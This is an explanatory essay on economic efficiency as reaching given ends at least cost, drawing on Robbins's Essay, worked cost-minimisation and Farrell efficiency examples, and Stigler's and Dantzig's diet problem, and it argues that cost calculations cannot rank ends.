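# Economic efficiency as least cost for given ends, and why it cannot rank the ends

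## What does it mean to call a way of doing something economical?

Economic efficiency, in one standard sense, means reaching a given end at the least cost. If two workshops make the same thousand chairs and one uses less timber and fewer hours of labour, that workshop is more efficient. The comparison works because the chairs are the same. To compare the efficiency of a chair workshop and a hospital, someone must first decide what each is for and how much its results matter.

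In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, the British economist Lionel Robbins (1898–1984) argued that only the way of reaching an end can be economical or uneconomical, not the end itself (Robbins 1932). He built his definition of economics around this point. In the revised second edition, he wrote: "There are only economical and uneconomical ways of achieving given ends" (Robbins 1935, p. 145).

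### Ends, means and cost

An end is a state of affairs that someone wants to bring about. A town council might want a pumping station to deliver safe drinking water to every house, and want the water to keep people healthy. The pumping station and the water are intermediate ends, because the council wants them to serve a further end. If the council wants health for its own sake, health is an ultimate end. Means are the limited resources and actions that people use to reach an end. In this example, they are land, pipe, pumps and some months of the engineers' time.

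Economists usually use "cost" to mean the most valued alternative that people give up when they use their means one way and not another. In everyday speech, the word just means the money someone pays. If the engineers would otherwise have repaired a bridge, and that was the town's best other use for them, the cost of their time is the repair the town gives up. Where prices exist, people can measure this cost in money.

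Robbins gives the example of making motor oil from coal (p. 37). Chemists in the 1930s knew how to do it, but the costs were too high for the price the oil would probably fetch. Robbins explains that in a competitive market, the costs are high because the same labour and equipment could make other things that consumers value more. (He allows that a monopolist who holds back some ingredient can also push costs up.) The cost of making the oil therefore depends on what else people want, not only on chemistry.

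A plan meets the least-cost criterion for efficiency if no cheaper plan reaches the same end. Suppose a council has only two ways to get safe water to every house, drilling wells for £4 million or piping water from a lake for £6 million. Both plans reach the end, but only the wells do so efficiently. A £3 million plan that leaves a fifth of the houses without safe water is cheaper, but it doesn't make the wells inefficient, because it reaches a different end.

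### Why there are no economic ends

In Robbins's time, most English-speaking economists defined their subject as the study of what causes material welfare. On that view, some ends (food, housing) are "economic" and others (music, prayer) are not. Robbins thought this misdescribed what economists do. The theory of wages explains an orchestra's pay as well as a sewage collector's. Talking to a parrot seems non-economic when Robinson Crusoe does it on his island, but not when he comes home and does it on stage for a living.

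Robbins argues that the cases all involve scarcity. On page 12 he gives four conditions under which a person has to economise: they want more than one thing, they lack the time or resources to have all of them in full, they could put that time and those resources to different uses, and the things they want differ in importance to them. If any one of these conditions is missing, the problem disappears. Manna from heaven may be scarce, for example, but nobody can economise on it if nobody can trade it or save it for later. On page 16 he therefore defines economics as the study of how people's behaviour relates their ends to "scarce means which have alternative uses". Many textbooks still repeat this definition in some form.

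That definition applies to any kind of end, and on page 24 Robbins concludes that economics is "entirely neutral between ends". He imagines a community of pleasure-seekers whom a preacher converts to austerity. The rent of vineyards falls, and the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises. An economist can explain the prices before and after with the same tools, without judging whether the conversion was good.

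Robbins answers two objections at this point in the *Essay*. The first is that making money seems to be an economic end if anything is. He replies on page 31 that people want money for what it will buy, which makes it a means. Only a miser wants it without limit for its own sake, and Robbins adds in a note that even then nothing is gained by calling the miser's end "economic". The second objection came from Sir Josiah Stamp, whose railway company had spared a sixteenth-century house in Birmingham that stood in the way of its sidings. Stamp argued that attention to beauty raises economic welfare in the long run. Robbins grants that perhaps it sometimes does, but says the choice is often "either bread or a lily" (page 30), and that someone who chooses the lily should not expect more bread as a result.

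He uses "end" a little more loosely than it is used above. He mostly means things people finally consume, such as bread, sleep or a seat at the theatre. In a note on page 15 he accepts that one could treat all of these as steps towards a single ultimate end, satisfaction. The argument still holds, because people cannot have all of them and must give some up.

### War, wheat and wages

On page 145, Robbins gives the criterion of economy as "the securing of given ends with least means". He then applies it to three policies that people often condemn as uneconomical.

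War is the starkest example. Suppose a government weighs all the issues and sacrifices involved in a war and decides that the result it expects is worth the sacrifices. However great they are, the war is uneconomical only if the government uses more lives, money or material than that result requires, for instance by sending ten ships where six would hold the same strait. The war may still be wicked, but that is a different objection from calling it uneconomical.

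Whether a protective tariff on wheat, a tax on imported grain that keeps the home price up, is economical depends on why the country wants it. Assume first that public policy aims to satisfy consumers' demands, as prices reveal them, as fully as possible. The tariff obstructs that end, so it is uneconomical except in what Robbins calls very special circumstances. Now assume that the country wants a food supply that will hold up in wartime, which shoppers don't express when they buy bread. The same tariff makes bread just as expensive and consumers just as poor, but because the end has changed, these losses no longer show that the tariff is uneconomical. A critic would have to show that the country could have the same security for a smaller sacrifice, perhaps by storing grain.

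Robbins's one condition for this, on page 153, is that the citizens know what they are giving up. He doubted that they usually did, because even educated people tended to look only at what a tariff does for the protected industry.

Robbins's own sympathies show in his discussion of the minimum wage. He holds that a wage above the level at which supply and demand balance "necessarily" causes unemployment and lowers the value of capital (page 146). A reader can reject that prediction and still follow the rest of his argument. He says the policy is not uneconomical if a society generally thinks that ending very low pay is worth the lost jobs and capital. A private individual may think that a society that makes this choice is giving up real happiness for "the false end of a mere diminution of inequality" (page 147), but there are no grounds in economics for that judgment.

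He does not say what would make a minimum wage uneconomical, but the criterion implies that some other measure would have to reach the same end with smaller losses. A state top-up to low earnings might be such a measure. It may reach the same end if people object to low incomes, but it does not if they object to employers paying low wages, and then its lower cost is irrelevant.

In all three cases, Robbins speaks as if a society had ends the way a person does. This is a large assumption, given that he also denied that science can compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

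### Crusoe's wood

Engineers also look for the best way to reach a given end, so what is left for economists to study? Robbins answers on pages 34 and 35 with Crusoe again, who now has a fixed stock of wood and no way of getting more. If he wants the wood only for a fire of a certain size, and has plenty of time, the problem is purely technical, and his knowledge of fire-making settles what he should do. Once he also needs a fence round his cabin, he can know everything about fires and fences and still not know how much wood to use for each. Robbins borrows a formula from the Austrian economist Hans Mayer, in which a problem of technique has one end and many means, while a problem of economy has many ends and many means.

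Suppose Crusoe has 100 logs, and a warm night takes five logs while a metre of fence takes two. He can have 20 warm nights and no fence, 50 metres of fence and no fire, or 10 warm nights and 25 metres of fence. If he ends up with 10 warm nights and only 15 metres, he has wasted 20 logs, and we can tell this without knowing which he wants more. The first three plans waste nothing, so knowing how to use wood well isn't enough to choose between them. He also has to know how much fence a warm night is worth to him. Each extra night uses wood that could have made two and a half metres of fence. He should burn more wood if he would give up three metres for another night, but build more fence if he would give up only two.

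Meeting "given ends with least means" can require weighing the value of different means, so it is not always just Mayer's problem of technique, in which the end is fixed and only the means are to be chosen. Suppose Crusoe can keep warm for a night with five logs and one hour of work, or with three logs and two hours. Neither method uses less of everything. To decide which is more economical, he must compare the value of two logs with the value of an hour. The logs are worth whatever the metre of fence he could build with them is worth to him, and the hour is worth whatever he would otherwise have done with it. Robbins keeps the fire problem technical only by assuming that Crusoe has ample time. In a note on page 32, he remarks that the choice between slate and tiles for a roof may well depend on their relative prices, and so has an economic side.

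"Given ends" must therefore include how much each end matters compared with the others, not just a list of what someone wants. Without these relative values, there are no costs to add up and so no least-cost plan. Robbins makes the same point on page 30, where he writes that economics takes ends "as given in scales of relative valuation".

Robbins seems to have seen the need for a ranking of ends more clearly over time. In 1932 he listed only three conditions for economising and left out the difference in importance between ends. He added it in 1935, explaining in a note that he had earlier thought it an unnecessary refinement. He argued that a person with two equally important ends would stand paralysed, like the ass between two bundles of hay. This argument is weak, because the person could toss a coin. The argument about costs is better, and another change in the later edition points towards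 it. On page 145, the terms "economical" and "uneconomical" become fully intelligible "once the ends by which they are valued are given", where "they" apparently refers to the means. The 1932 text lacks this clause. Critics have since questioned whether people have such a ranking before they look at the means, but the criterion as Robbins states it needs one.

### Where the view came from

Howson (2004), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance*, traced the argument through Robbins's lecture notes and notebooks. In 1926 he still told students, with some reservations, that economics studies the causes of material wellbeing. He later wrote "No No" in the margin. By his own account, a course on the economics of war changed his mind. His teacher Edwin Cannan had called the political economy of war a contradiction in terms, but Robbins found he had talked about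 it for some fifteen hours using the ordinary tools of economics. He had his new definition by the end of 1928. In lectures first given in 1930, he told students that an "economic justification" of a policy could show, at most, that it achieved its ends without wasting means.

Howson thinks the definition owed most to the English economist Philip Wicksteed, and sees echoes in it of the chapter "Business and the Economic Nexus" from his book *The Commonsense of Political Economy*. A passage from the book, included in Liberty Fund's *Philip Wicksteed on how impersonal economic relations help others*, is already neutral between ends. Wicksteed wrote that people in business serve each other's purposes to achieve their own, whatever those purposes are and whether or not they are selfish.

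Robbins could have taken the idea that no part of life is separately economic from the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises. In *Socialism*, which Robbins had read in German by 1925, Mises argued that people who choose between bread and honour, or love and money, judge both by the same test. The chapter *The Nature of Economic Activity* adds that one cannot sort actions into economic and non-economic by their immediate end, since material goods serve many ends that nobody calls economic. Robbins cited Mises for the war example in 1932 and dropped the note in 1935. However, Howson found that almost none of the Austrian references appear in the lecture notes, and concluded that Robbins's book looks more Austrian than it is.

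The German sociologist Max Weber supplied the rule about the observer. In *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics*, an essay that Robbins cites, Weber separates whether a science can be free of value-judgements from whether a teacher should voice his own in class. Robbins similarly held that an economist can record that people value something, and work out what follows, without valuing it himself (page 90). An economist may also hold views about ends, just as a botanist may hold views about the layout of gardens (pages 149–150).

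## Where does the end enter a calculation of least cost?

An efficiency score usually compares what comes out of a process with what goes in, and someone has to decide what to count. The American economist Paul Heyne argued this in his article on efficiency for Econlib, an online library of economics. The energy that comes out of any process equals the energy that went in, so if all of it counts, every process is perfectly efficient. An engineer gets a figure below 100 per cent only by counting the useful part of the output, and what is useful depends on what someone wants.

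### A light bulb in a chick box

Suppose an old-fashioned bulb draws 100 watts of electricity and gives off 5 watts of visible light and 95 watts of heat. As a lamp, it is 5 per cent efficient. A modern bulb that gives the same light from 12 watts is about 42 per cent efficient. A farmer then puts the old bulb in a box to keep chicks warm. She wants the heat that was wasted when the bulb lit her kitchen, and the walls of the box absorb the light and turn it into heat too. As a heater, the bulb is nearly 100 per cent efficient, although it works as it did before.

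There is a less trivial physical measure than the one Heyne used. Physicists can work out how much of the energy's capacity to do mechanical work a process destroys, and on that count processes differ a great deal. The bulb does badly as a heater, because a heat pump could deliver the same warmth for perhaps a third of the electricity by drawing the rest from the air outside. But this matters to the farmer only if she, or someone else, has another use for the electricity. (Sellers can call such a heat pump 300 per cent efficient because they don't count the outside heat as an input.)

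Heyne also concluded that terms like "technical efficiency" are meaningless, which goes too far. A glossary entry from Auburn University treats a steam engine's efficiency in turning heat into motion as objectively measurable. That is right once people agree that the engine is there to produce motion. Two engineers with good instruments will then get the same figure, whatever their other goals. Similarly, anyone can count Crusoe's 20 wasted logs, given that he wants fires and fences and has no use for spare wood.

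People also choose which inputs to count. Farmers often quote tonnes of wheat per hectare, but this figure counts only land as an input, as Coelli (1995) pointed out in *Recent Developments in Frontier Modelling and Efficiency Measurement*. An adviser who relies on it is likely to recommend too much labour, fuel and fertiliser, because using more of them doesn't lower the figure.

### Ten boxes at least cost

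To count every input, economists usually value each one at its price and add up the results. With two inputs, the least-cost problem is:

minimise w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, subject to f(x₁, x₂) ≥ y

The objective, or quantity to minimize, is the plan's cost, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the two inputs and w₁ and w₂ are their prices. Any acceptable plan must meet the constraint f(x₁, x₂) ≥ y, where y is the required output and the production function f gives the most output obtainable from those inputs with existing methods.

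The end enters mainly through the constraint, because somebody has to choose what f measures and how much of it is enough. Without a constraint, the cheapest plan is to buy nothing. Prices also reflect ends, though mostly other people's, as in Robbins's example of motor oil from coal.

Suppose a workshop makes wooden boxes using hand work at a bench, which costs £1 an hour, and machine time, which costs £4 an hour. With x₁ bench hours and x₂ machine hours it can make √(x₁x₂) boxes, and it needs ten. Ten hours of each would cost £50. If the workshop cut machine time to four hours, it would need 25 bench hours, and the total would be £41. With only two machine hours, it would need 50 bench hours, and the total would be £58.

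To find the cheapest plan, compare what the last pound spent on each input adds. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from a little more of it when the other input stays the same. Economists write f₁ for the marginal product of bench time and f₂ for that of machine time. At ten hours of each, both are half a box per hour. But a pound buys a whole bench hour and only a quarter of a machine hour, so a pound spent at the bench adds half a box and a pound spent on the machine adds an eighth. The workshop should move money from the machine to the bench, and go on doing so until the last pound adds the same in both places:

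f₁/w₁ = f₂/w₂

This is the first-order condition for least cost. It identifies the cheapest plan here because each input becomes harder to replace as the workshop uses less of it. If bench time and machine time were perfect substitutes, the workshop would normally buy only the cheaper one, and the condition would not hold. Here f₁/f₂ equals x₂/x₁, so x₂/x₁ must be 1/4, or four bench hours for every machine hour. Output is then 2x₂, so ten boxes take 5 machine hours and 20 bench hours. The plan (20, 5) costs £20 + £20 = £40.

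A different requirement or different prices would give a different least cost. The cost function, C(w, y), gives the least cost for any prices w and any required output y. For this workshop,

C(w, y) = 2y√(w₁w₂)

At prices of £1 and £4, this costs £4 per box. If the price of machine time fell to £1 an hour, the cheapest way to make ten boxes would be to use ten hours of each input, for a total of £20. The efficient plan would have changed even though the end was the same.

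The shadow price is how much the least cost rises when slightly more of the end is required. It is the slope of the cost function with respect to y, which here is £4 per box. The inputs give the same figure. At the plan (20, 5), an extra bench hour costs £1 and adds a quarter of a box, while an extra machine hour costs £4 and adds a whole box, so more output costs £4 a box with either input. The workshop still has to decide whether it wants an eleventh box at that price.

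The shadow price λ is the multiplier on the constraint in the expression w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + λ(y − f(x₁, x₂)). Setting the expression's slope with respect to each input to zero gives w₁ = λf₁ and w₂ = λf₂. Dividing one equation by the other gives the first-order condition again.

One can also reverse the problem by fixing the budget and maximizing output. With £40 to spend, the workshop can make at most ten boxes, using the same 20 bench hours and 5 machine hours. An extra pound buys a quarter of a box, so the multiplier is now the inverse of the earlier one. Economists call two such problems dual to each other.

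The budget version still needs an end because f counts boxes, even though nobody has to say how many boxes are enough. It also assumes more about what people want, since it treats every further box as worth having as long as the money lasts.

### Scoring a wasteful plan

Few real workshops match the least-cost plan exactly. Suppose this one uses 12.5 hours of each input to make ten boxes, when a well-run workshop could make 12.5 boxes with the same hours. It spends £62.50 on ten boxes that it could have made for £40, so its efficiency score is 40/62.5, or 0.64.

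In 1957 the British economist Michael Farrell proposed splitting such a score into two parts, technical and allocative efficiency. Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell (2004), in *Farrell's Technical Efficiency Measurement*, explain that the first means avoiding waste and the second means avoiding a poor mix of inputs, given their prices.

Coelli sets out the method on a diagram with one input along each axis. A line runs from the origin, O, to the workshop's actual plan, P, at (12.5, 12.5). Moving back along the line towards O cuts both inputs in the same proportion. The workshop could cut them as far as Q, at (10, 10), and still make ten boxes if it ran well. Its technical efficiency is the distance OQ divided by OP, which is 10/12.5, or 0.8.

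Q still costs £50, because it uses too much machine time. Further back on the line is R, at (8, 8), where the inputs cost £40. The workshop can't make ten boxes with eight hours of each. R only shows how far along the line the least cost of £40 would reach. Allocative efficiency is OR/OQ, which is 8/10, again 0.8. The two scores multiply to give the total: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In money, the workshop loses £12.50 by wasting time and £10 by using the wrong mix. (Farrell's own names were "price efficiency" for the allocative part and "overall efficiency" for the total, and some writers still use them.)

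The order of the two steps makes no difference in this example. Correcting the mix first, at the 12.5 boxes a well-run workshop would make, takes the cost from £62.50 to £50, and cutting back to ten boxes then takes it to £40. Both ratios are still 0.8. In many industries, however, the cheapest mix of inputs changes with the scale of production, so the order affects the split. Aparicio (2013) worked through a numerical example in which the differences were large.

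The workshop example also assumes that f is known, but an analyst has to estimate it from the records of real firms. Farrell suggested drawing the boundary of what is possible so that no observed firm outperforms it. A score of 1 then means that a firm does as well as the best firms in the sample, which may all be wasteful. Early versions of the method counted bad luck and measurement error as inefficiency. The stochastic frontier models that Coelli describes add a random error term to allow for both.

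According to Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell, regulators of public utilities now use Farrell's ideas, the World Health Organization has applied them to its members' health systems, and the British government has used them, controversially, to monitor public services. All of these users must decide what the outputs are before they can score anything, which is much harder for a hospital than for a box workshop.

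### One plan, two ends

Now suppose that a training college owns the workshop and wants ten trainees each to spend an hour at the bench and an hour on the machine. It has no use for the boxes. Bench time can no longer replace machine time, so the plan needs at least ten hours of each. The cheapest plan is exactly ten hours of each, which costs £50. If prices changed, the total might change, but ten hours of each would still be the cheapest plan as long as both prices were above zero.

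The hours, the costs and the number of boxes are the same whichever end the owner has, but the scores are not:

| Bench hours, machine hours | Cost | Score if the end is ten boxes | Score if the end is ten trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 5 | £40 | 1 | None: only five trainees get machine time |
| 10, 10 | £50 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 12.5, 12.5 | £62.50 | 0.64 | 0.8 |

A consultant who thinks the workshop exists to make boxes will tell an owner following the plan (10, 10) to cut the machine time and save £10. If the workshop exists to train people, taking that advice would ruin a sound plan. The hours and boxes are the same in both cases, so measuring them better would not show which advice to give.

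The most wasteful plan, in the last row, scores 0.8 for training because it still uses a quarter more time than it needs. Its equal mix of bench and machine time, which cost £10 too much when the end was boxes, is right for training, so its allocative score rises from 0.8 to 1.

An owner might want both ten boxes and ten trainees. The plan (10, 10) provides both if it runs well, and no cheaper plan does, so it scores 1 for this combined end too. Requiring the training as well as the ten boxes raises the least cost from £40 to £50. The owner can learn from the calculation that the training adds £10, but not whether it is worth that much.

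### The cheapest adequate diet

The American economist George Stigler made an early large calculation of least cost in *The Cost of Subsistence* (1945). He looked for the cheapest diet that would keep a moderately active man of 154 pounds adequately nourished for a year. He took his nutritional requirements from allowances that the US National Research Council had published in 1943. *The Diet Problem Revisited* (Bassi, 1976) lists the nine daily requirements: 3,000 calories, 70 grams of protein, 800 milligrams of calcium, 12 milligrams of iron, 5,000 units of vitamin A, 1.8 milligrams of thiamine, 2.7 milligrams of riboflavin, 18 milligrams of niacin and 75 milligrams of vitamin C.

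The problem has the same form as the workshop's, with more inputs and constraints. The objective is to minimize the food bill, which is the price of each food times the amount bought, added up over 77 foods. For each nutrient, the total amount in the foods bought must be at least the allowance. The bill and the nutrient totals are all weighted sums of the amounts bought, so this is a linear program.

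Nobody had a general method for solving such problems when Stigler wrote. He first removed every food that some other food matched or exceeded in all nine nutrients per dollar. A dollar's worth of pork roast, for example, held less of seven nutrients than a dollar's worth of flour, and neither food supplied any vitamin A or C. Fifteen foods remained, and MIT's *Stigler's Diet Problem* lists them. He then removed six more that were inferior to mixtures of other foods, and worked out a diet from the last nine by trial. At the prices of August 1939, his diet consisted of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans, and it cost $39.93 a year.

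In 1947, the American mathematician George Dantzig devised the simplex method for linear programs. It starts from any corner of the set of plans that meet all the constraints, and moves to a cheaper neighbouring corner until no neighbour is cheaper. In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) recalled that Jack Laderman, of the National Bureau of Standards, tested the method that autumn on Stigler's data. Nine clerks with hand-operated calculators spent a total of about 120 working days on nine equations in 77 unknowns. The true minimum was $39.69, only 24 cents below the figure Stigler had reached by trial.

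One can check this with the nutrient figures for twenty of the foods in *Stigler's Nutrition Model*, an example that comes with the GAMS optimisation software. Solving that model gives the right-hand column below.

| Food | Stigler's diet, yearly cost | Least-cost diet, yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat flour | $13.33 | $10.78 |
| Evaporated milk | $3.84 | none |
| Cabbage | $4.11 | $4.10 |
| Spinach | $1.85 | $1.83 |
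| Beef liver | none | $0.69 |
| Dried navy beans | $16.80 | $22.29 |
| Total | $39.93 | $39.69 |

### What each nutrient costs

The diet problem also has a dual. Imagine a chemist who sells pure nutrients as pills and wants to charge as much as possible for a full day's allowances. She can't price the nutrients in a dollar's worth of any food above a dollar, because the food would then be a cheaper source of them. The most she can charge for the day's allowances equals the least cost of the food diet, and her prices at that maximum are the shadow prices of the nutrients.

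With the same GAMS figures, meeting the day's allowances costs 10.87 cents. The shadow prices are about 0.88 cents for 1,000 calories, 3.2 cents for a gram of calcium and 1.6 cents for a milligram of riboflavin, with much smaller prices for vitamins A and C. Protein, iron, thiamine and niacin have a shadow price of zero. The flour and beans that supply the calories and calcium also provide about 145 grams of protein a day, more than twice the allowance, so raising the protein allowance slightly would not increase the cost.

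These prices also explain why the milk dropped out. A dollar's worth of evaporated milk contains nutrients worth about 96 cents, so it is a slightly poor buy, while a dollar's worth of liver contains nutrients worth exactly a dollar.

At its shadow price, the riboflavin allowance accounts for 4.4 of the diet's 10.87 cents, or about two fifths of its cost. Stigler thought that nutritionists had set such standards "perhaps prematurely and certainly very tentatively". The clerks had worked out the answer to within a cent for a requirement of 2.7 milligrams of riboflavin, but Bassi records that by 1975 the recommended amount had fallen to 1.6 milligrams, about 40 per cent less.

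Bassi solved the problem again with 117 foods at the prices in Illinois supermarkets in July 1975. With Stigler's nine nutrients at their 1945 levels, the cheapest diet cost $163.63 a year. With the same nine nutrients at their lower 1975 levels, it cost $139.14. Adding seven nutrients for which allowances now existed, including zinc, magnesium and vitamin B12, raised the cost by $20.44 to $159.58. All three calculations used the same prices, so the costs differ only because the definition of an adequate diet changed.

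Prices also affect which means are chosen. When Stigler repeated his calculation for August 1944 with the same nutrient requirements, evaporated milk and navy beans had become more expensive and dropped out of the diet, while pancake flour and liver were added. The cost rose to $59.88.

### What the nutrient list left out

Stigler knew his list of nutrients was incomplete. He wrote that the body needs about thirteen minerals, perhaps half as many vitamins, and almost half of the two dozen amino acids in protein. His constraints covered only calories, total protein, two minerals and five vitamins. A least-cost calculation takes no account of nutrients outside its constraints, so the diet supplies them only by luck. Later versions had the same problem. INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000) reports a men's diet and a women's diet that still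 fell short on copper and polyunsaturated fats and exceeded the upper limit for manganese.

The list of foods also left out nuts, fresh fish, many cheap vegetables and almost all fresh fruit, and Stigler thought a fuller list would certainly lower the cost. Omitting a food makes the least cost look too high because the calculation overlooks some of the means, whereas omitting a nutrient makes it look too low because the diet doesn't have to meet every requirement of a healthy diet.

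Even a complete list of nutrients would have left out taste. Professional dieticians of the time published low-cost diets that cost two or three times as much as Stigler's. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes passages in which Stigler attributes the difference to palatability, variety, the prestige of various foods and other cultural matters. He added that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone", and noted that a slightly larger budget would buy much more variety.

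Whether the dieticians were wasting money depends on what they were trying to do. If the end is to meet nine allowances, a diet at two or three times the minimum cost scores between 0.33 and 0.5. If the end is a cheap diet that a family will eat all year, 370 pounds of flour and 285 pounds of beans may not achieve it, and their low cost is then irrelevant. Stigler thought it useful to cost the physical needs separately from the rest, which seems right, because the comparison shows roughly how much people pay for taste and custom. Dantzig remembered a home economist who was furious about a footnote at the end of the article. In it, Stigler remarked that officials had recommended diets costing twice as much for reasons best known to themselves, although his own article gives those reasons.

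The choice of diet has affected how poverty is measured. In the 1960s, Mollie Orshansky drew up what became the official US poverty line by tripling the cost of a low-cost, nutritionally adequate diet, since the average family then spent about a third of its income on food. Conversable Economist gives this as a reason to take the diet problem seriously. If Orshansky had started from a bare minimum like Stigler's, and if that still cost a half or a third as much as the dieticians' diets, the poverty line would have been a half or a third as high, and far fewer people would have counted as poor.

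People still compute least-cost diets. Tufts University (2019) reports that a spreadsheet calculation for Boston gives a list roughly similar to Stigler's, with canned spinach prominent. The same page describes a class cooking competition in which judges named separate winners for convenience, cultural significance, least environmental harm and least cost.

Smith (1961), in *The Diet Problem Revisited*, kept a list of nutrients but changed what the diet was to minimise. He argued, not very solemnly, that the main dietary problem of a modern American at a desk was excess weight. So he dropped the minimum for calories and made calories the cost. With eight nutrient requirements and about thirty foods, the best daily diet was 14 ounces of haddock, 40 lettuce leaves, 1.4 cups of cooked turnip tops and a little under half a cup of wheat germ. It contained 349 calories and would have cost about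 $25 a month, and he assumed that grocers would give away the turnip tops. (Dantzig had tried something similar on himself in the early 1950s, with strange results.)

For Stigler's subsistence diet, 3,000 calories a day were part of the end, and flour and beans were good choices because they supplied calories cheaply. In Smith's diet, every calorie counted against a food, so the same calories that had been flour's main advantage became a reason to leave it out.

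## Why can cost not rank the ends, and what can it say about them?

Neither Stigler's least-cost diet nor Smith's low-calorie one gives anyone a reason to prefer saving money to losing weight. Least-cost calculations in general give no reason to prefer one end to another.

### Two people and one price list

Take two ends, A and B, and hold fixed the methods that people know and the prices of the means. Some plans reach A and others don't, and of those that reach it, one or more cost least. In symbols, if F(A) is the set of plans that reach A, and w·x is the cost of plan x at prices w, then the least-cost plans are

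M(A) = the plans x in F(A) for which w·x is smallest

M(B) is the matching set for B. To find either set, people need to know the methods, the prices and what counts as reaching the end. They don't need to know whether A matters more than B, and the formula has no term for anyone's opinion about that.

Suppose Anna thinks A matters more than B, and Ben thinks the opposite. They know the same methods and face the same prices, so M(A) and M(B) are the same for both. Anna carries out a plan from M(A) and Ben one from M(B). Each reaches their chosen end at least cost, so both are efficient. A complete list of methods, prices and costs fits both rankings equally well, so no one can conclude from it that A matters more than B without adding a premise about what matters.

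One of the two rankings may still be right. If A really is better, then Ben is mistaken, but not about his costs. Robbins went further, writing on page 150 that when people disagree about ends it is a case of "thy blood or mine", or else of live and let live. Someone who thinks that people can settle such disputes by reasoning can reject that remark and still accept the whole argument about Anna and Ben.

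The argument is also narrower than the claim that social scientists should keep their values out of their work. Whether or not that claim is right, an economist who openly campaigns for A still can't derive its importance from its price. In *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, Scarantino describes Robbins's value-free conception of economics as widely, though not universally, accepted. Hammersley (2017) reports that social researchers now widely reject Weber's similar proposal, mostly, he thinks, because they misunderstand it.

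Holding prices fixed is realistic for Anna if she is one shopper among millions, but Crusoe has no prices. His least-cost way to keep warm depends on how much he wants a fence. In a whole community, a change in what most people want changes the prices, as when Robbins's pleasure-seekers took up austerity. In these cases the costs depend on how people rank their ends. But nobody can discover the ranking from these costs, because they would already need to know it to work the costs out.

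Economists had made this distinction long before Robbins. In a note on page 151, he quotes Richard Cantillon, an eighteenth-century writer on trade, who considered the question of whether a large, poor population is better than a smaller, more comfortable one to be outside his subject. A valley that grows 1,200 sacks of grain a year can feed 400 people on three sacks each or 200 people on six, without wasting any grain in either case.

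### Twelve pounds and two ends

Most choices are about how much of each end to have, not which one to pursue. Suppose a mother has £12 a week for her son's lessons and no other use for the money. End A is swimming, which costs £2 an hour, and end B is music, which costs £3 a lesson. She wants both for their own sake.

She could buy six hours of swimming and no music, which we can write as (6, 0). She could also buy (3, 2) or (0, 4). Each of these bundles costs exactly £12, and she can't have more of one end without giving up some of the other, so all three are equally efficient. The bundle (3, 1) costs only £9. The £3 left over would have bought a second music lesson without any loss of swimming, so (3, 1) wastes £3. Anyone who knows that she wants both can see this waste without knowing which she wants more. (If she can buy only whole hours and lessons, (4, 1) and (1, 3) are efficient too.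 Each leaves £1, which buys nothing.)

At these prices, one music lesson costs as much as an hour and a half of swimming. What she should choose depends on how much she values music. The table shows how much each bundle is worth to three different mothers, in hours of swimming.

| A music lesson is worth | (6, 0) | (3, 2) | (0, 4) | Best bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour of swimming | 6 | 5 | 4 | (6, 0) |
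| 1.5 hours of swimming | 6 | 6 | 6 | Any of the three |
| 2 hours of swimming | 6 | 7 | 8 | (0, 4) |

In the table, the fourth music lesson counts as much as the first. But a mother who values each further lesson of the same kind less may prefer (3, 2) to either extreme.

She can't choose well without the price. Suppose she thinks a music lesson is worth 1.75 hours of swimming. At £3 a lesson, she can afford four, which are worth seven hours to her, so she should buy music. If the price rises to £4 and she values the two ends exactly as before, she can afford only three lessons, worth 5.25 hours, so she should buy six hours of swimming instead.

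Economists usually draw this problem with two kinds of lines. One line joins all the bundles she can just afford. The others, called indifference curves, each join bundles she likes equally well. Robbins remarks in a note on page 35 that the first line shows only the technical possibilities, and that the problem has no definite answer without the indifference curves.

For people who buy some of both ends, the price measures only the relative worth of a little more of each. Suppose lessons can be bought in any fraction. One mother spends three quarters of her money on swimming and buys 4.5 hours and one music lesson. Another spends three quarters on music and buys 1.5 hours of swimming and three lessons. If both have chosen well, each would give up a little swimming for a little more music at exactly 1.5 hours per lesson, because otherwise she could do better by moving some of her money. So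 the two mothers agree about the value of slightly more music but disagree about how much of a child's week should go to it.

The conflict is more obvious when two people share the money. If the mother wants (6, 0) and the father wants (0, 4), both proposals are efficient. An article from the Mises Institute argues that efficiency makes sense only in relation to people's ends, and that because those ends clash, people have to settle through politics whose ends will prevail. The parents may well agree on (3, 2) to keep the peace, but it is no more efficient than what either of them wanted. Weber took the same view of compromises between political parties in his 1904 essay *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy*, where he wrote that the middle course is not scientifically truer "even by a hair's breadth" than the extremes of left or right.

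### Cheapest first

Ranking ends by cost, with the cheapest first, would put doing nothing at the top, because it costs nothing. If an end comes in degrees, less of it would always rank above more. For the box workshop, nine boxes would rank above ten, and no boxes above nine. One could require the plan to achieve something worthwhile, but someone would have to decide what is worthwhile, and they couldn't work that out from the costs.

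When two ends are equally important, the cheaper one is the better choice. If the mother thinks an hour of swimming is exactly as good as a music lesson, she should buy swimming, because it costs £1 less. But she has already ranked the two by judging them equally good.

*Ethics and the Science of Economics* (2011) objects that Robbins's focus on minimising cost suggests an end, the accumulation of wealth, which is not ethically neutral. This is a fair criticism of ranking ends by cheapness, which treats the money left over as what matters. It is less convincing against Robbins, who holds that people have reason to save means only because they could use them for other ends. He points out on page 15 that people don't economise on air, since using some for one purpose leaves no less for another. The article also grants that the suggestion is implicit and not inherent.

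But perhaps avoiding waste is good in itself. *The Economic Point of View* (Kirzner, 1960), a history of how economists have defined their subject, describes a similar argument by the economist A. L. Macfie. Macfie accepted most of Robbins's scheme, but held that economising adds a new end to those people started with, and that this new end changes the others. Kirzner compares the idea with Thorstein Veblen's "instinct for workmanship", a taste for effective work and a dislike of futile effort.

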